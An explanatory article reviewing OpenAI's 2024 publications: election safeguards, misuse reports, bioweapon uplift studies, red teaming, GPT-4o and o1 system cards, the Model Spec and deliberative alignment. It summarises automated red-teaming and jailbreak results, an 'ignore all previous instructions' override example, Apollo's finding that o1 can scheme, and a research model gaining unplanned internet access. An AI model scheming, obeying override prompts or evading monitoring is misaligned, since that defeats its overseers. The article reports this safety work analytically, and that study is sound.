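# OpenAI's blog in 2024: elections, the Model Spec, o1 and the restructuring plan

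## What did OpenAI publish in 2024, and how did it handle the year's elections?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In November 2022 it released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public, and by May 2024 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, according to an NPR story. The company's best model in January 2024 was GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. That training lets it answer questions, translate and write. Subscribers used GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and other companies paid to build it into their own products.

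OpenAI announced its products on its blog, and much of what outsiders knew about its safety work also came from there. When it releases a major model, the company usually publishes a system card, which reports its safety tests and the model's known risks. Part of that testing is red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave to find its faults. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, is its policy for rating a model's catastrophic risks and deciding whether it may release the model. These documents are best read as OpenAI's account of itself.

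| Date in 2024 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Policy on the year's elections |
| 31 January | Study of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack |
| 14 February | First misuse report, with Microsoft, on state-linked hackers |
| 15 February | Preview of Sora, a video generator |
| 8 May | Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave |
| 13 May | GPT-4o, a model for text, sound and images |
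| 30 May | Report on five covert influence operations |
| 16 August | Report on an Iranian influence operation |
| 12 September | Preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers |
| 9 October | Misuse report covering more than 20 operations |
| 5–20 December | "12 Days of OpenAI", including the release of Sora |
| 27 December | Plan to change the company's structure |

During the "12 Days", OpenAI made an announcement on each of twelve working days. Its page for the series starts with the full version of o1 and a new ChatGPT Pro subscription, followed by Sora, a search tool, a phone number for ChatGPT and a Santa mode for its voice feature. On the last day the company previewed its next reasoning model, o3, invited safety researchers to apply for early access, and published deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about safety rules. This mix of serious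 research and Christmas novelties is fairly typical of the blog.

### The elections policy

About 50 countries had elections in 2024. In *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, OpenAI (2024) barred developers from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying because it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. It also banned chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, or real institutions, such as a local government. It banned applications that discourage voting too, for example by giving a false date or claiming that a vote is meaningless.

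Other measures were changes to the products. The image generator DALL-E would reject requests for images of real people. Images from DALL-E 3 would carry a cryptographically signed record of their origin, in a format from the industry coalition C2PA. When Americans asked ChatGPT where to vote, it would refer them to CanIVote.org, under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State. Before the European Parliament elections in June, OpenAI added a similar referral that sent users to the Parliament's own site.

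The image labels had a weakness, since a screenshot does not copy the signed record. OpenAI has since added SynthID, an invisible watermark in the image itself that can survive a screenshot (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Bernard (2026), citing OpenAI's own guidance, notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that a determined person can still strip both signals.

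An outside check on the campaigning rule came on the same day as the January post. Jesse McCrosky, a researcher working with Mozilla's investigations lab, used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to request personalised ads about the US election. He got them in perhaps five minutes with no special tricks, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024), although OpenAI's usage policies prohibited campaign material aimed at specific demographics. McCrosky inferred that the company had neither trained the model to refuse such requests nor instructed it to, though he allowed that moderators might still review accounts afterwards. He had not heard from OpenAI when he wrote.

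One person ran this experiment on one day, so we can't infer from it how often ChatGPT would have complied in October. But it shows that in January OpenAI mostly wasn't enforcing its rule on campaign material.

On 8 November, three days after the US vote, OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT had handled election-related requests. In the month before the election, roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses encouraged people asking for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The company also estimated that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL-E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

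These figures all count the times a safeguard worked. To judge the safeguards, a reader would also need to know how many times they should have worked. DALL-E would have refused nearly all requests for pictures of those politicians if users made 251,000, but only half if they made 500,000, and OpenAI's published number would be the same either way. Nobody outside the company can tell how many people asked how to vote and got no link, or got a link next to a wrong deadline. The number of refusals also doesn't show how many people tried to deceive anyone, because someone who rewords a request twenty times may add twenty refusals to the total, and many people who want a picture of a president have no plan to deceive.

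OpenAI gave no figure for the rule McCrosky had tested. It also wrote that it had worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, but it gave no test result for that either.

### Hackers and propagandists

The misuse reports are better evidence because OpenAI named groups in them and described what they did. In the February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI and Microsoft identified five hacking groups. Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon had links to China, Crimson Sandstorm to Iran, Emerald Sleet to North Korea, and Forest Blizzard to Russia. OpenAI closed their accounts.

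The groups had mostly asked for help with routine tasks such as looking things up, translating technical papers and fixing code. Forest Blizzard read about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet searched for defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text that could be used for phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. Crimson Sandstorm researched how malware escapes detection. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered such groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools without AI.

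By October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations of all kinds since the start of the year, including some by hackers. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group that sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help and attached a file, "some problems.zip", containing malware that would have given them control of the computer. Security filters stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes. CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and a history of attacks on water systems, asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment. Another Iranian group, STORM-0817, wanted help with Android spyware and a tool for copying data from Instagram. It seems to have tested the Instagram tool on a journalist critical of the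 Iranian government.

OpenAI again judged that its models had added little, but that judgement was about the models of 2024 and is now out of date. Bernard describes recent AI agents as good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and OpenAI now offers makers of voting machines special access to its models so they can find such weaknesses first.

Influence operations are campaigns to sway public opinion through accounts or content that hide who is behind them, and they need a different measure. OpenAI used the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond the accounts that started them. A Category 2 campaign may post on several platforms without attracting interest from real communities. A Category 3 campaign shows some sign of attracting that interest, and a campaign reaches Category 4 when mainstream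 media amplify it. The scale's author, Ben Nimmo, was by then OpenAI's principal investigator.

The table below combines OpenAI's October report with two earlier ones, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) and *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (August 2024).

| Report | Operation and origin | Use of OpenAI's models | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
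| May | Bad Grammar, Russia | Code for a Telegram bot; short political comments | 2 at most |
| May | Doppelganger, Russia | Comments in five languages; articles and headlines | 2 at most |
| May | Spamouflage, China | Research on social media; posts in several languages; code | 2 at most |
| May | International Union of Virtual Media, Iran | Long articles for a linked website | 2 at most |
| May | Zero Zeno, a commercial company in Israel | Articles and comments, briefly on India's elections | 2 at most |
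| August | Storm-2035, Iran | Articles for five fake news sites; comments on both US candidates | Low 2 |
| October | Accounts in Rwanda | Comments on Rwanda's elections | 2 |
| October | A2Z, United States | Fake personas; comments, many in praise of Azerbaijan | 2 |
| October | Stop News, Russia | Articles and images for sites posing as British and African news outlets | 3 |

The operators got more text out of the models, with fewer language errors, than they could have written alone, but they mostly failed to attract readers. Storm-2035 ran a dozen accounts on X, some posing as progressives and some as conservatives, and most of its posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments. Other operators carelessly posted ChatGPT's refusal messages. Stop News had more success offline than online. A school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire announced "information partnerships" with its websites.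 The item in the October report that reached the most people was a hoax. Someone, probably in the United States, faked an error message to make an X account look like a Russian bot that had run out of ChatGPT credit, and the joke went viral.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence for low engagement, since likes and shares are public and OpenAI published web addresses that other investigators could follow up. Meta, which sees the posts themselves on Facebook and Instagram, reported a compatible finding in the same week of May. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Meta found that AI had not hurt its ability to disrupt such campaigns. The case of A2Z is also close to a natural experiment, because the accounts that investigators had identified stopped posting when OpenAI cut off A2Z's access in early June, and they stayed silent through the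 European, British and French election periods.

Some of A2Z's accounts started posting again in late August, and a few of the new posts looked like AI text that had not come from OpenAI's models. After OpenAI bans an operator, it can't see what he does with a rival's model or a freely downloadable one, so its statistics don't include that activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of actors who use several AI models. Banned operators also come back to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) records a second ban on the Iranian operation, less than a year after the first.

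A bigger problem is that OpenAI could only rate the operations it caught. It investigated Storm-2035 after a report from Microsoft, Stop News after one from Meta, and SweetSpecter after a tip. More careful operators might have escaped notice, and they may well be the effective ones. Even for the campaigns it caught, OpenAI could see the prompts better than the results, and it admitted in May that it does "not always know how content generated by our products is distributed". Likes measure attention, but they don't show whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. So the reports are decent evidence against a wave of viral AI propaganda from ChatGPT in 2024, but they can't rule out less visible successes.

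### Sora's staged release

OpenAI showed its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but did not release it to the public. Red teamers tested it, and The Washington Times (2024) reports that a select few reviewers and influencers also had access. In slides for a California Senate committee that May, OpenAI (2024) mentioned among its election precautions that Sora was not on the market.

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, about five weeks after the US vote. Users could make clips of up to 20 seconds, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reports that only a small group of invited testers could make clips of people, while the company watched for patterns of misuse. In *Sora is here*, OpenAI promised to let more users upload images of people as its defences against deepfakes improved.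 OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card* describes similar caution with the next version, which was released by invitation at first, with restrictions on all video uploads and on photographs of people.

Staging a release this way is easier to verify than a count of refusals, since anyone with an account could test Sora's limits. But it delays misuse only of OpenAI's own product, and a forger in October 2024 could use another company's video generator.

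### The rules and the reports in 2026

OpenAI has since narrowed its ban on campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the banned activity as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, analyse polling, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce mass emails, personalise ads, choose which voter should get which message or run a public chatbot. McCrosky's five-minute ads would still break the rules, and so would individual messages that a human reviews before sending. In June 2026 Bernard had noticed that OpenAI's election statement sounded looser than its formal policy, which prohibited any use for political campaigning. The narrower definition somewhat reduces that difference.

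OpenAI's reasoning has also changed. In 2024 it wanted to learn how persuasive its tools were, but now it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt. As of 20 October 2026, it also refuses political advertising on its platform, and ChatGPT shows live Associated Press vote counts for US and Brazilian elections. In 2024, ChatGPT sent people elsewhere for results.

OpenAI has continued to publish misuse reports, and its ratings of the campaigns have risen. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, described accounts that promoted a self-styled expert community in Israel. OpenAI put that campaign at the lower end of Category 3, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, placed a Russian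 campaign in Category 5 and an Iranian one in Category 4. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that these were the first campaigns OpenAI had considered high-impact.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting republications, in about a dozen real outlets. The Russians controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America and spread forged recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake clip of a water company employee warning that the government would cut off La Paz's water. The government had to issue a denial.

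Most of the 2024 operations had failed to find an audience, but both of these campaigns reached one through established media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that this approach seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. It is much less clear that AI was the reason. The research centre's local staff produced most of its material themselves, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's investigators, who thought both campaigns closely resembled earlier ones from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

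## How did OpenAI test whether its models were dangerous?

OpenAI's misuse reports covered harm that people had already attempted. Some dangers are too severe to study only after someone attempts them, so the company also ran experiments to find out what harm people could do with its models. The first of 2024, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, was published on 31 January. It measured uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had. A chatbot that repeats a dangerous fact adds little risk if people can find the same fact in a minute with a search engine.

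### The bioweapons study

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours, under supervision, to write answers to five research tasks. The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific had designed one task for each stage of creating a biological threat. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that would answer dangerous questions, while the students with GPT-4 got the ordinary one.

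A virologist from Gryphon graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the grades. An answer that missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though OpenAI cautioned that chatbots write long answers and people don't always write down everything they find. GPT-4 didn't save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

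The study can't show whether GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because only the experts had the version that rarely refused. By OpenAI's rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good part of their time trying to get around the safeguards.

### The argument over significance

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if GPT-4 made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if that probability is below 0.05. But anyone who runs enough tests will get some "significant" results by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

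OpenAI compared two groups of people on five measures for each of five tasks, which would make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 92% chance that at least one of them fell below 0.05. The corrected threshold would be 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. (OpenAI didn't state the number it used, so 50 is an illustration.)

A threshold this strict also makes real effects easy to miss, especially with only 25 people in each arm. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

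Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thought this footnote undid the reassuring conclusion. He argued that the correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tests many unrelated hypotheses and reports whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that calls for one test and no correction. He guessed that the mistake was innocent.

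Marcus has the stronger argument. OpenAI designed the study as a tripwire, and it said in the same post that missing a risk may do far more harm than a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes real risks easier to miss. Still, a single test is more convincing when researchers commit to it before they see the data, and Marcus asked for a larger study with one preregistered test.

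Marcus's other figures are weaker. He pointed out that experts were four times as likely to succeed on one task with GPT-4, because 4 of 25 reached a score of 8 with it and 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded anyway, a random split would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, by a one-sided Fisher's exact test. The difference therefore proves little on its own, and Marcus picked this task out of five.

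He also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the random split happened to put stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on all five.

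GPT-4 without refusals probably helped experts write somewhat better answers, but it's unclear whether a gain of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how large an effect would be dangerous. It had found that much of the dangerous information was already easy to find online. Because bioterrorism is still rare, the company suspected that the real obstacles were laboratory access and skill, which a written test can't measure.

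### Later evidence on uplift

OpenAI repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and rated that model Low for biological threats, according to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). The results for o1 were more worrying. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that 46 biologists compared the model's answers with some of the best answers experts had written using only the internet. A version of o1 without the final safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy.

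OpenAI rated o1 Medium risk because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It reasoned that novices would still lack hands-on skills that a model can't replace. It had made a similar argument for o1-preview in September. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Luca Righetti objected that OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test of this claim. OpenAI had released o1-preview before that test concluded, relying on three multiple-choice tests instead.

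Righetti was later a senior author of a trial that did put novices in a laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, whose safety filters for dangerous biology were switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five laboratory tasks that together modelled work with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

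So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, and participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. So OpenAI's claim about o1, an older model, was probably right, but the company hadn't yet shown it in 2024.

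AI made a much bigger difference on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. They report that accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, an odds ratio of 4.16. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

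One exception was a long virology problem, on which the group with AI did no better than the other group. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the searching, where AI would have helped. Their explanation is tentative because a mistake in the instructions also affected the problem.

Both studies used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. OpenAI didn't wait for their results. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach the High rating for biology. The next month OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.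 In January 2024 OpenAI had described an uncertain result as mild, but by July 2025 it treated uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards.

### Red teaming by people and by programs

Unlike an uplift study, which starts from a danger someone has already thought of, red teaming can also turn up unexpected faults. OpenAI presented two papers on red teaming in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (21 November 2024).

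*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI works with outside testers. Staff decide which risks matter most for a model, then look for people who know about them. For GPT-4 they wanted expertise in the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misinformation and biased pictures.

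They also have to choose which version to give testers. Testing an early model without safeguards can show what it is capable of, but some of its faults may be gone by release. Testing the finished product is the most realistic, but by then the public is using it too.

Testers record their prompts, the model's answers and how serious they think the risk is. OpenAI then decides whether an answer breaks its policies or whether the company needs a new policy. It can also turn the prompts into automatic tests for future models. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a larger set and to check whether the system refused or safely reworded each request.

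Ahmad and colleagues count independent assessment among the benefits of this work. The assessment is only partly independent, since OpenAI chooses the testers, instructs them and decides what to do with their findings. The paper calls for thresholds set by outsiders and for accountability once testers have found a risk. It also warns that findings go out of date as a model changes, and that judging a model's answers takes more expertise as the model improves.

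Programs can try far more attacks than people can, but their attacks tend to be either ineffective or repetitive. If researchers ask a language model for attacks, it produces varied ones that rarely work. If they train it by reinforcement learning, which scores its outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, it finds an attack that works and keeps repeating it. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to generate attacks that were both varied and effective.

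They first had a language model write thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success. Then they let the attacker make several attempts at each goal, rewarding it for succeeding and for using a different style from its earlier attempts. The table shows their results against GPT-4 Turbo when the aim was to draw out unsafe answers.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Variety (higher is more varied) |
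|---|---|---|
| Asking a model for attacks | 1% | 0.24 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 |
| Earlier method that rewards novelty | 69% | 0.08 |
| New method | 79% | 0.14 |

The new method produced attacks about seven times as varied as those from ordinary reinforcement learning, but they succeeded less often. An attack counted as successful whenever OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the answer. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether attacks had achieved the specific goal they were given, only about 3% had, and the attacker had mostly learned to set off the filter.

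In a second experiment, on instructions hidden in outside text such as web pages, the researchers rewarded it only for achieving the assigned goal. It did better there, succeeding 35% of the time, against 2% for simple prompting. The researchers acknowledged that results varied a lot between training runs, and that an attacker might score well by exploiting a flaw in the automatic grader.

### GPT-4o's voice and its week of tests

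OpenAI had more than 100 people from outside the company test GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages. Ten of them began with unfinished versions of the model, and by the last phase 65 were talking to it through the iPhone app.

On rare occasions, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. This ability is unsettling and could help fraudsters impersonate people. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, and added a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, though it sometimes cut off legitimate speech, particularly in conversations that weren't in English.

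Under the Preparedness Framework, GPT-4o scored Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. Its written arguments narrowly reached Medium for persuasion. They were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The highest category score sets the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated Medium, the highest rating at which OpenAI allowed release.

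Testers squeezed the work behind those ratings into a single week to meet the May launch date, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed up. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but thought it was enough. Leaders had also agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if anything alarming came up.

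Both sides agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was enough. Many of the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected that the process left little room for an unexpected result. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after its text version was public. OpenAI held back the voice features at first, which gave more time to test them.

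### o1's mixed results

OpenAI asked red teamers to talk to o1 and GPT-4o side by side, without telling them which was which. In conversations where at least one answer seemed unsafe, they judged o1 safer 60% of the time and GPT-4o safer 28% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

The results were less favorable to o1 in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with roughly 3.5% for GPT-4o. For harmful requests that combined text and images, the rates were 5% for o1 and 4% for GPT-4o. o1 did slightly better only on malicious code, at 5% compared with 6%.

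These results can both be true, because OpenAI found that once someone had got past o1's refusals, it gave longer and more detailed answers, and more of them crossed the contest's threshold for severity. Some of the red teamers who preferred GPT-4o had noticed the same thing. When asked how to attach a rope for rock climbing, for instance, o1 gave a detailed answer, which might lead a climber to rely on it too much. OpenAI reported the contest results as percentages, without the number of attempts, so it's hard to tell how much of these small differences is due to chance.

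METR, a research nonprofit, tested how well an earlier version of o1 could carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. For such tasks, a model needs scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffolding, partly by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours per task.

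METR thought o1 might be capable of more than this. A modest amount of work on the scaffolding had already improved the score a lot, so more work might improve it further. About 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly. METR also didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. It had seen o1 solve a reasoning problem that every public model it tried had failed to solve.

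Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested o1 in scenarios designed to bring out scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users don't share. It found that o1 was capable of basic scheming.

OpenAI rated o1 Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical and biological threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. It told readers to treat its evaluations as a "lower bound" on the risk, since better prompting, further training or longer use might reveal more risk. A Low rating therefore means the testers didn't find a serious danger with the methods and time they had.

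### Review before release in late 2026

OpenAI's risk ratings have risen considerably since then. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

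In 2024 OpenAI's rules barred the release of any model that still scored above Medium after safeguards. Astra's rating describes what the model can do, so it isn't directly comparable with those post-safeguard scores. But the rating does mean that the case for releasing Astra rests on the strength of its safeguards, whereas the case for releasing GPT-4 rested largely on how little the model could help.

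OpenAI now also reviews models well before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out three stages. Researchers first keep a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The model must pass one review before staff can use it, under close monitoring, and a second before the public can. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

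*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during that pause, argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

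## How did OpenAI say its models should behave, and how did it train them to?

On 8 May 2024, OpenAI published the Model Spec, a draft description of how it wanted its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), researchers and AI trainers would use the Spec as a guideline for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the Spec's text. By December, it had published a method for teaching models its safety rules directly from the text of those rules.

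### The Model Spec

| Part of the 2024 draft | Contents |
|---|---|
| Three objectives | Assist the developer and user; benefit humanity; reflect well on OpenAI |
| Six rules | Follow the chain of command; comply with the law; give no hazardous information; respect creators' rights; protect privacy; produce no "not safe for work" content |
| Ten defaults | Assume good intentions; ask clarifying questions; help without overstepping; suit both chat and use by other programs; stay objective; encourage fairness and kindness; don't try to change anyone's mind; express uncertainty; use the right tool; be thorough but efficient |

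The objectives give a general direction. Developers and users can't override the rules, but they can change the defaults.

The chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor for a 9th-grade student, giving hints but never the answer. The student has to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The student then tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should still withhold the answer, offer to work through the problem together, and ask how the student would turn the description into an equation.

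GPT-4o, which OpenAI released five days later, was bad at this. In o1's system card, OpenAI reported a test in which users tried to trick a maths tutor into giving away the solution. GPT-4o refused 58% of the time when a developer message told it not to give the solution, but only 33% of the time when a system message did, even though system messages rank higher. o1, which was trained on examples of conflicting messages, refused 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. It still did worse than GPT-4o on one related test, in which a developer tried to make the model reveal a secret phrase.

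OpenAI was less sure about the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, a user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, OpenAI preferred a reply saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade anyone over one that called the claim a misconception. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it raises the question of how far a model is responsible for not reinforcing misinformation.

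The preferred reply has some merit. The model has already stated the fact once, and a lecture probably wouldn't persuade a flat-Earther. A chatbot that tried to change the minds of 100 million users would also be worrying, especially in an election year. But in this reply the model treats a settled fact like a matter of taste, and the same politeness could be dangerous if the user were wrong about the dose of a medicine.

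OpenAI's February 2025 revision of the Model Spec put more weight on truth. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a section called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users towards an agenda but should give critical feedback when appropriate. The revision also embraced intellectual freedom, under which a model should be willing to discuss any idea, however controversial, as long as doing so doesn't cause significant harm, so detailed instructions for a bomb remain forbidden. OpenAI put the text in the public domain and based some of the changes on pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

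By March 2026, OpenAI treated truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction could override, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A model may infer a user's preferred tone from context, but it shouldn't adjust its account of the facts that way. Under this rule, a model can write a speech in the voice of a flat-Earther if a user asks for one, but it shouldn't change its own position merely because the user insists that the Earth is flat.

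OpenAI makes a bigger change to the objectives in the same account. In 2024, "benefit humanity" was one of three objectives meant to give models a sense of direction. OpenAI now describes it as the company's own goal, which models should not pursue on their own initiative. They should follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that training a model to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would put the company in the position of judging morality for everyone.

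The chain of command makes models more predictable, but it also makes their behavior depend heavily on OpenAI, which is at the top. The company has promised never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately compromise a model's objectivity, but outsiders would find a breach hard to detect.

### o1 and its hidden reasoning

OpenAI changed how it trained models to follow written rules with o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024 alongside an early version, o1-preview. o1 writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to improve this reasoning by noticing its mistakes, dividing hard steps into easier ones, and trying another approach when one fails.

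Accuracy rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time o1 spent thinking about each question. OpenAI plotted accuracy against the computing used for each on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computing by the same factor. Accuracy kept improving, but each further gain of the same size took more additional computing than the last.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average (the post's appendix gives 9%). o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. OpenAI has since replaced o1 with several generations of stronger models.

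Users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the original because of user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. Monitoring works only if the model writes down its thoughts honestly, so OpenAI wrote that "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also didn't want to show users reasoning that it hadn't trained to be acceptable.

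### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published on 20 December, sets out how the company taught these models its safety rules:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. It gives this model a set of prompts together with the safety rules that apply to each. The model writes its reasoning, which refers to the rules, and an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples.
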